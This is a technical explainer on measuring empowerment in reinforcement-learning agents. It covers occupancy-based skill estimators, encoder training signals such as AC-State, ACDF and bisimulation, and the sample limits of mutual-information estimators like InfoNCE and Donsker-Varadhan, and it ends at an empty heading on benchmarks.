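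$$p^z(s_+\mid s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^z(s_+\mid s')\big]+\begin{cases}1-\gamma & \text{if } s_+ \text{ is } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With probability $1-\gamma$, the look-ahead is zero steps and the agent is still in $s$. Otherwise, the agent moves to the next state and the same rule applies there. Temporal-difference learning uses this recursion as a training target, adjusting the prediction for each state towards the prediction for the next one.

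The kitchen's occupancy under the skill "go to the kitchen and stay" can be computed from two separate recordings, even if neither contains the whole journey. One shows a step from the hallway into the kitchen, and the other shows someone staying in the kitchen. With $\gamma=0.99$, the second recording implies that the kitchen's occupancy starting from the kitchen satisfies $p=0.01+0.99\,p$, so $p=1$. The first then implies that its occupancy starting from the hallway is $0.99\times1=0.99$.

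Two networks model the occupancies. $Q^z(s_+\mid s,a)$ is conditioned on the first action, and $V^z(s_+\mid s)$ averages over the actions that the skill would choose. In training, $s_+$ is a random state from the dataset, which almost never equals the current state when states are continuous. The $1-\gamma$ term in the recursion applies only when the two are equal, so the researchers add a second loss in which $s_+$ is always the current state.

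### A cloud for each skill

Both networks work in a latent space of $d=256$ dimensions. An encoder $\phi$ maps a state and a skill to a point, another encoder $\psi$ does the same for a future state, and the modelled occupancy falls with the distance between them:

$$\log V^z(s_+\mid s)=-\frac1d\,\big\|\phi(s,z)-\psi(s_+)\big\|^2$$

This distribution is a Gaussian centered at $\phi(s,z)$, with a variance of 128 in every dimension. The method can therefore sample from a skill's future without generating an actual state.

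The policy update uses the clouds to find out how one skill's choice of action would change the total:

1. For skill $z$ in state $s$, replace its occupancy with the one $Q$ predicts for the actions the policy proposes.
2. Keep the occupancies of the other 49 skills as they are, and compute the mutual information between skill and future.
3. Adjust the policy to increase this information, with a penalty for choosing actions far from the recorded one.

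In the second step, the samples come from the old clouds, so the method weights each sample by how much more or less likely the new occupancy makes it. The networks for $Q$, $V$ and the policy all learn together for a million training steps. Afterwards, the empowerment estimate for any state is

$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}}(s)=\frac1K\sum_{z}\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\log V^z(\psi_{z,m}\mid s)-\log\frac1K\sum_{z'}V^{z'}(\psi_{z,m}\mid s)\right]$$

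where $\psi_{z,1},\dots,\psi_{z,M}$ are samples from the cloud of skill $z$. If a typical sample is much more probable under its own skill than under the average of all 50, the estimate is high.

The formula amounts to a channel that picks one of 50 points and adds noise with a standard deviation of 11.3. With only two skills, points that far apart would give 0.16 bits. The channel's samples are unlikely to resemble real futures. If the model fits its targets, the current state has an occupancy of at least 0.01, which puts its features within 34 units of each skill's point. A typical sample lies about 181 units away, where the modelled occupancy of a real state would be $e^{-128}$. The part of the noise that all skills share cancels in the formula, so the estimate can still rank states sensibly. But the estimate measures the information in a model, so model errors can make it too high or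 too low. A decoder's errors cannot push its average score on fresh experience above the true information.

### Why precise behaviour hides the differences between states

As described earlier, the mutual information saturates when the skills and the world are deterministic and no two skills share a state after the start. For 50 skills, the value is

$$\gamma\log_2K=0.99\times5.64=5.59\text{ bits}$$

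This is also the most that any set of 50 skills can reach. An ant robot can reach it in a dead end by leaning in 50 slightly different ways, or at a junction by walking to 50 distant places. The estimate is then the same in both places, so it can't be used to tell where the agent has more control. Using more skills only raises the maximum.

Noise on the actions separates the two cases. Suppose an agent moves along a line by the value of its action at each step, and each action has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the value Garg and colleagues use. After 100 steps, the noise gives the agent's position a standard deviation of 0.1. Two skills whose intended actions differ by 0.001 end up only 0.1 apart on average, so the final position gives 0.16 bits of information about which skill the agent used. If the intended actions differ by 0.01, the skills end up 1 unit apart, which gives almost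 the full 1 bit. Without noise, both pairs would give 1 bit.

By this argument, the amount of noise should affect the estimate. Yet when the researchers varied the noise's standard deviation from 0.0001 to 0.1 in a maze task, the final average estimate barely changed, which they present as robustness. The skills may have led to places so far apart that even the strongest noise didn't mix them up. The fixed width of the clouds in latent space may also have limited the resolution more than the action noise did. Reporting how the whole map changes with each source of noise would help distinguish these explanations.

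### What the maps show

Garg and colleagues trained the estimator on recordings from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In one maze, estimated empowerment was highest at the two corridor junctions and fell towards dead ends and corners. In another, it dropped sharply at the entrances of teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, as it should, because the agent cannot influence which exit it reaches.

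In a soccer arena, the peak in estimated empowerment followed the ball, even when the ball was in a corner. The estimate rose as the ant robot walked up to the ball, dropped when it kicked the ball away, and rose again when it caught up. A robot arm had higher estimated empowerment when it was about to grasp a cube than when it was carrying one. The researchers explain that the arm has fewer options while carrying the cube because it has to keep its gripper closed.

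The soccer map and the decoder in SEE's Ant task both cover the full state. In the Ant task, the robot went to the middle of the arena and ignored the ball. This may not conflict with the soccer result, because the ball was only 1.5 metres from the middle. Placing the ball in a corner for SEE as well would show whether the two methods agree. If they disagree, the recordings might explain why, since many show robots playing with the ball.

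The data can also make estimated control falsely low in some places. One soccer dataset consists of short segments, and those near the ball mostly show dribbling. When the penalty for departing from the recorded actions was 0.001, the map of estimated control peaked at the ball. Raising the penalty to 0.01 produced a map with low values there, because all 50 skills imitated the dribbling and became indistinguishable. A reader who didn't know what to expect would conclude from the second map that the ball reduces the robot's control.

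Garg and colleagues consider true potential empowerment intractable to compute in continuous environments, so they had no ground truth and judged the maps by whether the peaks appeared where the layout suggests they should. This check can expose a bad map, but it cannot show whether 4 bits at a junction is close to the maximum. Tests on small grids, where exact values are available, could measure how far the learned skills fall short.

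### The baselines and the exploration tests

The researchers adapted four existing estimators to recorded data, and none produced a comparable map.

| Baseline | Information it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive scores, adapted from EELMA | Between one recorded action and the future | Noisy, with only the coarse trends |
| Contrastive scores with actions from a learned imitation of the data | Between one action and the future | No useful map |
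| Donsker-Varadhan bound | Between one action and the future | Extremely large values |
| Learned skill labels (DADS) | Between a skill and the future | At its ceiling of $\log K$ almost everywhere |

The first three measure the effect of a single action under the recorded behaviour. This is a form of effective empowerment, so even perfect estimates could have given different maps. DADS is closer in aim, but it used 15 skills instead of 50 and had no policy. It labels recorded pairs of states so that the labels are easy to tell apart, which can succeed even where no agent could choose between the outcomes.

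In a more practical test, Garg and colleagues used the finished estimator to guide agents that were learning to reach distant goals. Rewarding empowerment directly could have kept the agents at junctions, so the researchers trained a network to predict the highest empowerment estimate anywhere along a trajectory, before or after the current step. An agent could then earn the bonus by passing through a state with a high estimate, without staying there.

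Adding the bonus to a standard goal-reaching method improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and left performance about the same in the other four. Neither soccer dataset was among the five, although the soccer maps had closely matched expectations. The bonus also helped in several tasks when combined with a reward for novelty or with skills learned beforehand from the same data. The researchers chose the weight of the bonus separately for each combination and reported results for the best one, which favours the bonus over the plain method.

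## Choosing the latent space

An estimator can only detect control over features that the encoder preserves. SEE uses hand-chosen features, but usually a network has to learn them, and what it preserves depends on its training signal. The channel's output must include the controllable features $y$, and the starting context must also include $w$, the features that change the effects of actions. The remaining features, $e$, are irrelevant and don't change the exact capacity, but they take up room that a small latent space may need for $y$ and $w$.

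### Predicting pixels and predicting features

An autoencoder is trained to reduce the difference between an image and its reconstruction. Every pixel counts equally, so a television that fills 1,000 pixels has more weight than a door lock that fills four. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) give the example of a divided motorway in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. An autoencoder learns a different code for every arrangement of cars on the opposite side, although those cars cannot interact with the agent. When they trained an autoencoder on images of a real robot arm with nine positions, the autoencoder merged positions that look alike.

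Measured control depends on the size of the latent space. A large latent space keeps nearly everything in the picture, including footprints and shadows. If the space is small, it keeps only whatever fills most of the picture, so the measurement leaves out control over small objects.

In latent prediction, the network predicts the features of the next observation from the present features and the action, without generating the next image. Joint-embedding world models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) work this way. V-JEPA 2 first learns an encoder from video without recorded actions, and a second stage of training adds a predictor that receives a robot's actions. Because training also shapes the features being predicted, they could collapse to constants, which are trivial to predict, so these methods need a safeguard against collapse.

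Even with that safeguard, a predictable feature may not be controllable. Suppose the latent space has room for one binary feature, and the scene contains a sign that blinks at every step and a lamp that follows the agent's switch 90% of the time. Training the encoder to predict favours the sign, because its next state is certain. If the encoder keeps only the sign, measured control is zero, although the agent has 0.53 bits of control over the lamp. The lamp is even harder to predict if the encoder learns from video without the actions. Lamb and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees that latent prediction keeps everything relevant to control.

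### Predicting the action

An inverse model predicts the agent's action from the features before and after it. This is the same task as decoding the action to measure control, but here it trains the encoder. If the agent chose its actions without regard to $e$, then $e$ doesn't help to predict them, and training doesn't reward the encoder for representing it. Knowing whether a door is locked does help, because when the agent hasn't moved, we can rule out that it tried the door only if the door was unlocked.

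However, an encoder can keep very little information and still allow accurate prediction over a single step. Suppose a circular corridor has 30 cells, and the agent can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay. An encoder that numbers the cells 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on makes every action predictable, because the number goes up by one, goes down by one (counting round from 0 to 2) or stays the same. Control over one step is correctly measured as $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Over ten steps the agent can reach 21 cells, which is 4.39 bits, but the control measured with three numbers is still only 1.58 bits. On the robot arm, a one-step inverse model merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions, which are far apart.

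Yonathan Efroni and colleagues proposed predicting actions over several steps, but their algorithm had to restart the agent from the same state in every episode. Lamb's group removed this requirement in a method called AC-State (agent control-endogenous state):

1. Let the agent act at random, or follow plans that depend only on the learned code.
2. Take two observations $k$ steps apart, where $k$ is a random number up to a maximum $K$.
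3. Train a network to predict the first of the actions between them from the two codes and $k$.
4. Penalise codes that carry more information than this prediction needs, by adding noise to the features and rounding them to one of a finite set of codes.

In the circular corridor, two steps clockwise and one step anticlockwise lead to cells with the same number, so the three-number code already fails at $k=2$. The fourth step is necessary because an encoder that kept the whole image would predict the actions just as well.

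AC-State found the position of a robot arm and ignored the television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys around it. In a world of nine mazes, each with its own agent, it represented only the agent whose actions it received. Its finite set of codes is also convenient for measuring control, because one can count how often each action leads from one code to another and run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the resulting table, without assuming anything about latent noise or scale. But the theory requires a finite number of states, which excludes continuous control, and Lamb and colleagues consider the method infeasible for arms with many joints and robots that handle several objects.

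### How far ahead the encoder has to look

Lamb's group claimed that $K$ need not exceed $D$, the number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states furthest apart. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives a counterexample with four states and $D=3$. From state a, the agent can go to b or d. From b it always goes to c and then back to a, and from d it goes straight back to a.

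Within three steps of leaving a, the agent can never reach both c and d at the same step, so AC-State with $K=3$ can merge them. After four steps, the agent can be in any of the four states and has 2 bits of control. With c and d merged, the measurement is still exact for one, two and three steps, but gives only 1.58 bits for four. Measured control may therefore be too low when the measurement horizon is longer than the encoder's training horizon.

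Levine and colleagues prove that $K=2D^2+D$ is always enough if the dynamics are not periodic. That is 21 steps in this example, and 20,100 steps when $D$ is 100. They also show that the required $K$ can grow with the square of $D$, so a much better general bound is impossible.

With periodic dynamics, no $K$ is enough. In their example, an agent at a junction enters a left or a right loop. Each loop passes through two rooms and returns to the junction on the third step, and the agent's actions have no effect inside the loop. If $k$ is given, the network can predict the first action just from which loop the agent is in, so AC-State merges the two rooms in each loop. Over two steps, an agent in the first room has no control, while an agent in the second room has 1 bit because it reaches the junction after one step and can choose a loop on the next. When the rooms are merged as starting points,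 both get 0.5 bits.

Levine and colleagues' method, ACDF, adds a second loss for predicting the next code from the current code and action. This gives the two rooms different codes, since one room leads to the other, which leads to the junction. Latent prediction alone is a poor guide to control, but here it distinguishes states that action prediction does not.

Periodicity matters for $w$ in particular. The proofs for both methods assume that everything relevant to control changes deterministically and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A changing feature that the agent can't influence meets both conditions only if it runs through a fixed cycle, like a lock on a timer, and such a cycle makes the dynamics periodic. The proof for ACDF covers this case, but multi-step action prediction alone isn't guaranteed to keep the lock's state. If people turn the lock at random, neither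 proof applies.

Both methods also need data in which the agent didn't react to $e$. Bastankhah and colleagues tested AC-State in a maze with one added noise input, using policies that mixed movement towards a goal with movement driven by the noise. When the policy was 95% independent of the noise, the encoder largely ignored it. The encoder represented the noise more strongly at 60%, and more strongly still at 20%. If we then estimate control from the same recordings, using a context that omits the noise, we count the correlation between noise and action as control.

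### Bisimulation

Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are again bisimilar. Amy Zhang and colleagues turned this definition into a training signal in 2020. For two states $i$ and $j$, their encoder makes the distance between the codes $z_i$ and $z_j$ match

$$|r_i-r_j|+\gamma\,W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards, $\hat P_i$ and $\hat P_j$ are a learned model's predictions of the next code after the action taken in each state, and $W_2$ measures the distance between two distributions.

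A feature that never affects the reward can disappear from the latent code even if the agent fully controls it. In a maze, Bastankhah et al. changed the reward from the distance to a goal to the distance from a vertical line, and the encoder became much less sensitive to the vertical coordinate. On the open grid, an encoder that keeps only the horizontal coordinate reduces five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to $\log_2 11 \approx 3.46$ bits.

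Bisimulation should at least remove $e$ whenever the reward doesn't depend on it. In the maze, it removed noise that changed independently at every step, but not noise that persisted from one step to the next. The learned model could predict the persistent noise, so two states that differed only in noise had different predicted futures, and the encoder kept them apart. Keeping every state separate also satisfies the definition of bisimulation, and the training method doesn't guarantee the coarsest solution.

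| Training signal | Controllable ($y$) | Relevant, not controllable ($w$) | Irrelevant ($e$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the image | Kept if it fills enough pixels | Kept if it fills enough pixels | Kept if it fills enough pixels |
| Predict the next features | Kept if predictable | Kept if it helps prediction | Kept if predictable |
| Predict one action | Only what identifies the last action | Kept where it helps to identify the action | Dropped if the data policy ignored it |
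| Predict the first of several actions | Kept up to the training horizon, with gaps if periodic | Favoured, but not guaranteed | Dropped if the data policy ignored it |
| Match rewards and futures | Kept if it affects the reward | Kept if it affects the reward | Dropped in theory, sometimes kept in practice |

Of these, the multi-step inverse model with a forward loss has the best theoretical support for measuring control, if one can collect suitable data and accept a finite code.

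### An early use of empowerment to shape a world model

InfoPower, the method in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL*, adds an empowerment term to the training of a world model. The model's latent state $Z_t$ should carry as much information as possible about the image $O_t$, subject to a condition that, summed over time, has the form

$$I(A_{t-1};Z_t\mid Z_{t-1})+I(R_t;Z_t)-L_t\ \ge\ c_0$$

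The first term rewards latents from which one can infer the last action, and the second rewards information about the reward $R_t$. $L_t$ measures how far the latent state is from the model's prediction based on the previous latent state and action. If the latent space is too small to hold the whole image, the condition determines which information is encoded first. A contrastive comparison between images replaces reconstruction, because reconstruction would preserve everything, including distractors.

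The researchers tested InfoPower on simulated robots with natural videos playing behind them. In some tests, the background also contained other robots, which the agent couldn't control. The researchers report up to 20% more reward than earlier methods after a million steps, and 30% higher sample efficiency at 100,000 steps. InfoPower also uses the empowerment term to reward the policy for actions that are easy to infer, so these results don't isolate the term's effect on the encoder.

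The term has two weaknesses as a measure of control. It covers only one step, so by itself it wouldn't rule out the three-number code for the circular corridor. It can also reward leakage, because the paper derives the term for an encoder that receives only the image, but its algorithm computes the latent state from the previous latent state, the last action and the image. The encoder could therefore raise the term by copying the action into the latent state. $L_t$ wouldn't penalise the copy, because the prediction also receives the action and can reproduce it perfectly. The results don't show whether this happened, but shuffling the actions, as described earlier, would test for it.

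### What the starting context has to keep

Levy, Allievi and Konidaris train an encoder of the starting observation to maximise empowerment itself. In their set-up, skills act on the code instead of the observation, and the output is the raw observation a few steps later. A sufficient statistic of an observation $o$ is a summary $x$ that predicts the next observation, for every action, as well as $o$ does. Levy and colleagues prove that no encoder $f$ of the starting observation gives more empowerment on average than one that outputs sufficient statistics:

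$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}(f(o))\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}(x(o))\big]$$

The proof has three steps:

1. If a code merges several starting points, the results of each skill are a mixture of its results from those points. The mixture carries no more information about the skill than the separate cases do on average.
2. Once the true starting point is known, a policy that acts on $x$ can reproduce what the policy acting on the code did there.
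3. That policy may not be the best one for this $x$, so choosing the best one separately for each $x$ can only raise the information.

The corridor of three cells illustrates the first and third steps. When the agent couldn't tell the two ends apart, its empowerment was 0.58 bits, achieved by choosing left, right and stay equally often. Revealing which end the agent is at, but keeping those frequencies, raises the information to 0.92 bits. At the left end, "left" and "stay" have the same result, so equal frequencies are not optimal. Choosing the best frequencies for each end gives the full 1 bit.

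Levy and colleagues illustrate aliasing, the merging of different observations into one code, with an agent in a square room. If all positions share one code, "move right" and "move down" can each end almost anywhere, and an observer can hardly tell them apart. The agent also has to use the same skills in every corner. In the bottom right corner, the useful skills move the agent up or left, but in the top left corner the same skills only push it into the walls.

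They conclude that empowerment is a principled way to learn sufficient statistics. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because an encoder can reach maximum empowerment without being sufficient. Suppose the observation includes a clock. A sufficient statistic has to keep the clock's time to predict the next observation, but an encoder can drop it without losing any control. This is useful for measuring control, since maximising empowerment needn't preserve $e$.

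In the four image worlds described earlier, the trained encoder gave between 6.5 and 9.2 bits, compared with 2.7 to 5.2 bits for a randomly initialised encoder that stayed fixed. Agents could also learn to reach goals using the trained code but failed every such task with the random one. Unexpectedly, the trained code also scored higher than the raw observation, by 11.0 bits to 6.6, in a room where the agent received its coordinates and two random numbers. The raw observation is a sufficient statistic, so by the theorem no code can have higher empowerment. But the scores are lower bounds based on the skills that training found, and the researchers suggest that the learned code made good skills easier to find. An encoder can therefore score higher because it helps learning, even if it keeps no more of what matters for control.

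### One representation for starts and another for outcomes

The theorem covers only the starting state. Bastankhah and colleagues study a decoder that infers the skill from representations of both the starting state and a future state, $q(z\mid\phi(s),\psi(s_+))$. The forward representation $\phi$ groups states that offer the same future control, and the backward representation $\psi$ groups states that are equally good evidence of the skill. As described earlier, an open and a locked door need different forward representations but can share a backward one, and forcing both representations to merge the same states can reduce empowerment from 0.69 to 0. That drop was calculated exactly in a very small world, and the loss in a trained network may be different. Current skill-learning methods learn one representation per state, which has to keep every distinction needed for either the starting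 or the future state.

Their main theorem is that some empowerment-maximising set of skills ignores $e$. Suppose a television is on or off at the start and has no effect on movement. Skill A goes left if it is on and right if it is off, and skill B does the opposite. Anyone who knows whether the television was on can tell the skills apart, so they carry 1 bit. "Always left" and "always right" also carry 1 bit, and anyone can tell them apart without looking at the television. The proof generalises this replacement to agents whose skills react to $e$, which can instead always behave as though $e$ were in the condition that makes their skills easiest to distinguish.

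Skills A and B are still optimal, and a decoder for them has to represent the television. To conclude that the learned features ignore $e$, Bastankhah's group therefore makes two minimality assumptions. The first is that each representation may distinguish two states only if they imply different probabilities for the skills. The second is that, among policies that lead to the same distribution of future states as each other from every starting state, the skills use those whose actions depend least on the state. As stated, the second assumption doesn't exclude A and B, because no policy that ignores the television leads to the same places as A from both starting conditions. The conclusion requires the stronger assumption that skill sets that ignore $e$ are chosen over equally good ones that don't.

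### What both representations can miss

A good encoder should drop $e$ but keep everything relevant. Bastankhah's group also gives a case in which neither the forward nor the backward representation keeps everything relevant. Two states, H and K, are equally likely to result from any action, so they share a backward representation. From both, action 1 always leads to J and action 2 always leads to L. Action 0 leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. Skills that maximise empowerment never use action 0, because its results are less distinctive, so H and K also share a forward representation.

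This omission doesn't affect measured control, which is 1 bit in both states. An agent in H could imitate action 0 by choosing action 1 a fifth of the time and action 2 otherwise. But a world model built on these features would predict the effect of action 0 wrongly, which matters if, for instance, action 0 takes less energy than the other two.

The researchers also prove that backward representations distinguish all states that differ in $y$ or $w$ if two conditions hold. These features must change deterministically, and for any two combinations of their values, there must be a start from which the agent can reach both in exactly $n$ steps. But the second condition excludes $w$, because if $w$ changes deterministically and the agent can't influence it, every route from a given start leads to the same value of $w$ after $n$ steps. The guarantee therefore covers only features the agent can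 control, which excludes a lock that other people operate, whether or not they follow a timetable.

In the game with swapped jump and crouch buttons, the forward representation can merge the two layouts without hurting a decoder, but a policy that received only this representation couldn't reliably choose the right button. In Levy's framework, the policy acts on the code, so a sufficient statistic has to keep the layout, which determines what each button does. Features that are good enough to measure an agent's control may therefore lack information the agent needs to act.

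### Tests with added noise

The thousandfold difference in sensitivity between relevant inputs and noise, reported earlier, comes from encoders that Bastankhah and colleagues trained with METRA. They added random inputs that persisted over time: 5 to the two coordinates of a point in a maze, 10 to the 29 numbers that describe the ant robot, and 300 to the pixels of a simulated kitchen. Agents that then learned a task from the frozen features earned much more reward than agents that learned it from the noisy inputs.

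In the maze, the features also ignored noise that was correlated in ways not seen during training, and a linear function of the features recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. The researchers had not enforced minimality, so they checked whether the small size of the networks was enforcing it implicitly. Enlarging the policy to five layers, the skill decoder to eight layers and the skill from 2 to 16 dimensions did not make the features more sensitive to noise.

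However, the noise was easier to ignore than most real distractions because it came through separate inputs, which a network can ignore by giving them no weight. A television behind a robot, by contrast, changes the same pixels as the robot does, as in the tests of InfoPower and AC-State. The results also support the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem is about maximising information, whereas METRA rewards distance in latent space.

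### Training an encoder on the quantity it measures

An encoder trained to maximise measured control can still be used to measure control without overstating it if its features are computed from observations alone and the score is a skill decoder's average on fresh experience. The features can't carry more information about a skill than the observations do, and the decoder's average score can't exceed the information in the features. The score therefore can't exceed the true value, and training the encoder can only bring it closer. Without these conditions, training can inflate the score by enlarging the features against a fixed latent noise or by copying the action, as described earlier.

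A valid lower bound can still give a misleading comparison, because the encoder learns from the skills the agent already has. Suppose an agent has learned to walk in eight directions but has never touched a lamp that it could switch on or off. A minimal encoder keeps the direction and drops the lamp, and the measurement correctly gives 3 bits for these skills. If the agent later learns to set the lamp as well, it has 16 distinguishable results, or 4 bits. The old encoder still gives 3 bits, so an agent rewarded by this measurement has no reason to practise with the lamp. Levy and colleagues alternate between retraining the encoder and the skills, so the encoder can learn to represent the new behaviour, but only after the agent has tried it often enough to affect training.

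For the same reason, an encoder's low sensitivity to a feature is weak evidence that the agent can't control that feature. One can test this by freezing the encoder, choosing the agent's actions at random or from a new set of skills, and training a second decoder to identify the behaviour from the full observations. If it does much better than a decoder trained on the features, the encoder has discarded evidence of control. Repeating the measurement with an encoder trained on another signal, such as AC-State's, would show how much the ranking of states depends on the training signal.

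### When the agent sees only part of the world

Most of these guarantees assume that the current observation contains everything relevant. AC-State and ACDF need each observation to determine the latent state, which fails when one object hides another. Bastankhah and colleagues assume full observability and describe the partially observable case as unexplored. Levy and colleagues allow hidden states, but require the current observation and action to predict the next observation as well as the whole history would. A single image of a moving pendulum doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't show the speed.

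Replacing the single observation with a summary of the history can repair Levy's result. The summary must predict future observations and be updatable from each new one. The same three-step argument then applies. The output should still be only the latest observation. If it included the history, it would contain the agent's own past actions, which would count as control in every state.

The result that an agent can ignore $e$ doesn't hold in its original form when part of the state is hidden. Suppose the agent can't see the lock on a door, but a sign beside the door shows whether it is locked. The sign doesn't affect movement, so an agent that could see the lock could ignore the sign. With the lock hidden, the sign is the agent's only evidence of whether the door is locked. In the earlier example of a door that is unlocked half of the time, an agent that reads the sign has 0.5 bits of control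 on average, and one whose encoder drops the sign has 0.32.

Two weaker guarantees hold even when the agent cannot see the whole state. Later features carry no more information about the agent's choice than the observations the network computes them from, and a skill decoder gives a lower bound on that information. Levy and colleagues also prove that the average empowerment of sufficient statistics is at most that of the true states, which extends a result by Capdepuy from fixed action sequences to skills that react. When states are hidden, the empowerment measured with even the best encoder of observations may therefore be lower than that of an agent that fully knows its starting state.

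## Why the estimates fail in high dimensions

The guarantee for a skill decoder applies to its average score over unlimited fresh experience. A real estimate comes from a limited number of trials, and in a high-dimensional space hardly any two trials are alike. Some of the resulting errors affect every estimate of mutual information. Others arise because empowerment is a maximum, and maximizing an estimate favors errors that raise it.

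### How much a sample can certify

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that estimates a lower bound on mutual information from samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever process produced the data. With $N\ge 50$ samples, at least 96% of the method's estimates are no higher than $2\ln N+5$ nats, however large the true information is. For a million samples, that limit is 47 bits.

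The proof resembles the birthday problem. If $N$ draws are all different, the variable could have infinitely many possible values, or only a small multiple of $N^2$, because $N$ draws from that many values rarely include a repeat. A method that assumes nothing about the data has to allow for the smaller number, in which case the information can't exceed the logarithm of that number.

McAllester and Stratos also prove a tighter limit of $\ln N$ on the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ that a method can certify when it knows $p$ completely but has only $N$ samples from $q$. Replacing a fraction $1/N$ of $q$ with $p$ reduces the divergence to $\ln N$ or less. But at least a quarter of the time, $N$ samples from this mixture include none from the added part, so they look exactly like samples from $q$. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) applies this limit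 to mutual information and concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information. By that rule, certifying 20 bits takes $2^{20}$ samples, about a million.

An agent that measures its own control can do much better, because it chooses how often to use each skill and so knows $H(Z)$ exactly. It only has to estimate the decoder's average loss, $-\log_2 q(Z\mid s,F)$. If this loss always lies between 0 and $L$ bits, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average over $N$ fresh trials understates the true average by no more than

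$$L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Suppose an agent has $2^{20}$ equally likely skills, and a decoder recognises all of them. We mix the decoder's answer with 1% of a uniform guess, which caps the loss at $L=20+\log_2 100=26.6$ bits. With 10,000 trials and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.40 bits and the certified value is 19.6 bits. The million-sample limit therefore doesn't apply here.

This calculation is valid only if the decoder is final before the trials begin, the trials are independent, and the agent draws its skills without regard to the starting state. Successive steps of one episode are not independent trials. For all the bounds on a map of 1,000 states to hold together with 99% confidence, each margin has to be 1.6 times as wide.

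The sample size also matters in training the decoder. A training set of 10,000 trials covers fewer than 1% of the $2^{20}$ skills. If the skills' results have nothing in common, the decoder scores only about 0.2 bits on fresh trials. It can identify skills missing from the training set only if similar skills have similar results, as when $z$ specifies a place to walk to.

The limit does apply when the distribution of actions is unknown, as with recordings of unknown behaviour. Poole, Ozair and colleagues point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that one can still compare how much two variables reveal about a third, because the third's unknown entropy is the same in both cases. This makes it possible to compare two encoders on the same recordings, but not two states, since the recorded behaviour may have been more varied in one of them.

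### The ceiling of InfoNCE

InfoNCE, the contrastive estimator that SEE uses, compares the true skill $z_1$ with a set of $K$ candidates that includes it:

$$\hat I=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(s,s',z_1)}}{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f(s,s',z_k)}}\right]$$

The numerator is one of the $K$ positive terms in the sum, so the ratio is at most $K$ and the estimate at most $\log_2 K$. The candidates usually come from the training batch, so a batch of 256 limits the estimate to 8 bits.

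Estimates are compressed even before they reach the ceiling. Suppose that one state allows $2^9$ perfectly distinguishable skills and another $2^{12}$, and that the score $f$ is ideal. With 256 candidates, the estimates are 7.55 and 7.94 bits, because another candidate is sometimes the same skill. The true difference of 3 bits shrinks to 0.39, which random variation between runs could easily hide.

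*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) names two common remedies: using larger batches and storing earlier examples to reuse as candidates. Poole and colleagues note that the ideal score doesn't depend on the batch size, so one can train with small batches and use a large one only for the final measurement. This works particularly well for skills, because an agent can draw a million alternative skills without acting in the world. If there are few enough skills, it can compare all of them, which removes the ceiling.

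Leaving the true skill out of the sum removes the ceiling, but the estimate is then no longer a lower bound. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so subtracting it makes the estimate too high.

### The variance of the Donsker-Varadhan bound

The Donsker-Varadhan bound, which MINE (mutual information neural estimation) and one of the baselines for recorded data use, avoids the ceiling. For any score $f$,

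$$I(Z;F)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

A shuffled pair combines a skill with the features from an unrelated trial. The best score for a pair is $\log r$, where $r$ is how many times more often the pair occurs among true pairs than among shuffled ones. The average of $r$ over shuffled pairs is exactly 1, but most of that average comes from rare pairs with very large ratios.

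With $2^{20}$ equally likely skills that each have their own result, $r$ is $2^{20}$ for a matching pair and 0 for every other pair. A sample of 256 shuffled pairs contains no match 99.98% of the time. The sample average is then 0 instead of 1, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the estimate is infinite. A network's scores are finite, so in practice the estimate is very large instead of infinite. This may explain the extremely large values that Garg and colleagues obtained when they tried this bound on recorded data.

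Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the variance of the average of the ratio $r$ over $n$ shuffled pairs is at least $(e^{I}-1)/n$, with $I$ in nats. The table's columns show how quickly three requirements grow: the number of candidates needed to raise the InfoNCE ceiling to the true value, the number of shuffled pairs needed to reduce the standard deviation of the average ratio to 0.1, and the number of fresh trials needed to give a decoder a margin of 0.5 bits with 99% confidence.

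| True control | Candidates (InfoNCE) | Shuffled pairs (Donsker-Varadhan) | Fresh trials (decoder, $H(Z)$ known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 25,500 | 2,000 |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 409,500 | 3,200 |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 105 million | 6,500 |

Song and Ermon's remedy, SMILE, limits $f$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ in the second term. A narrower range lowers the variance but can bias the estimate. In *DEMI* (2020), SMILE and MINE grossly overestimated a true value of 30 nats over 100,000 training steps, although both are derived from a lower bound. The paper's new method also overestimated eventually, but it didn't diverge in the same way.

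Poole and colleagues instead interpolate between InfoNCE and a bound that behaves much like Donsker-Varadhan. A weight $\alpha$ raises the largest possible estimate from $\log K$ to $\log(K/\alpha)$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. With 64 candidates and $\alpha=0.01$, the limit is 12.6 bits instead of 6. But the variance rises as $\alpha$ falls, and none of the bounds they tested had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

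### What benchmarks show

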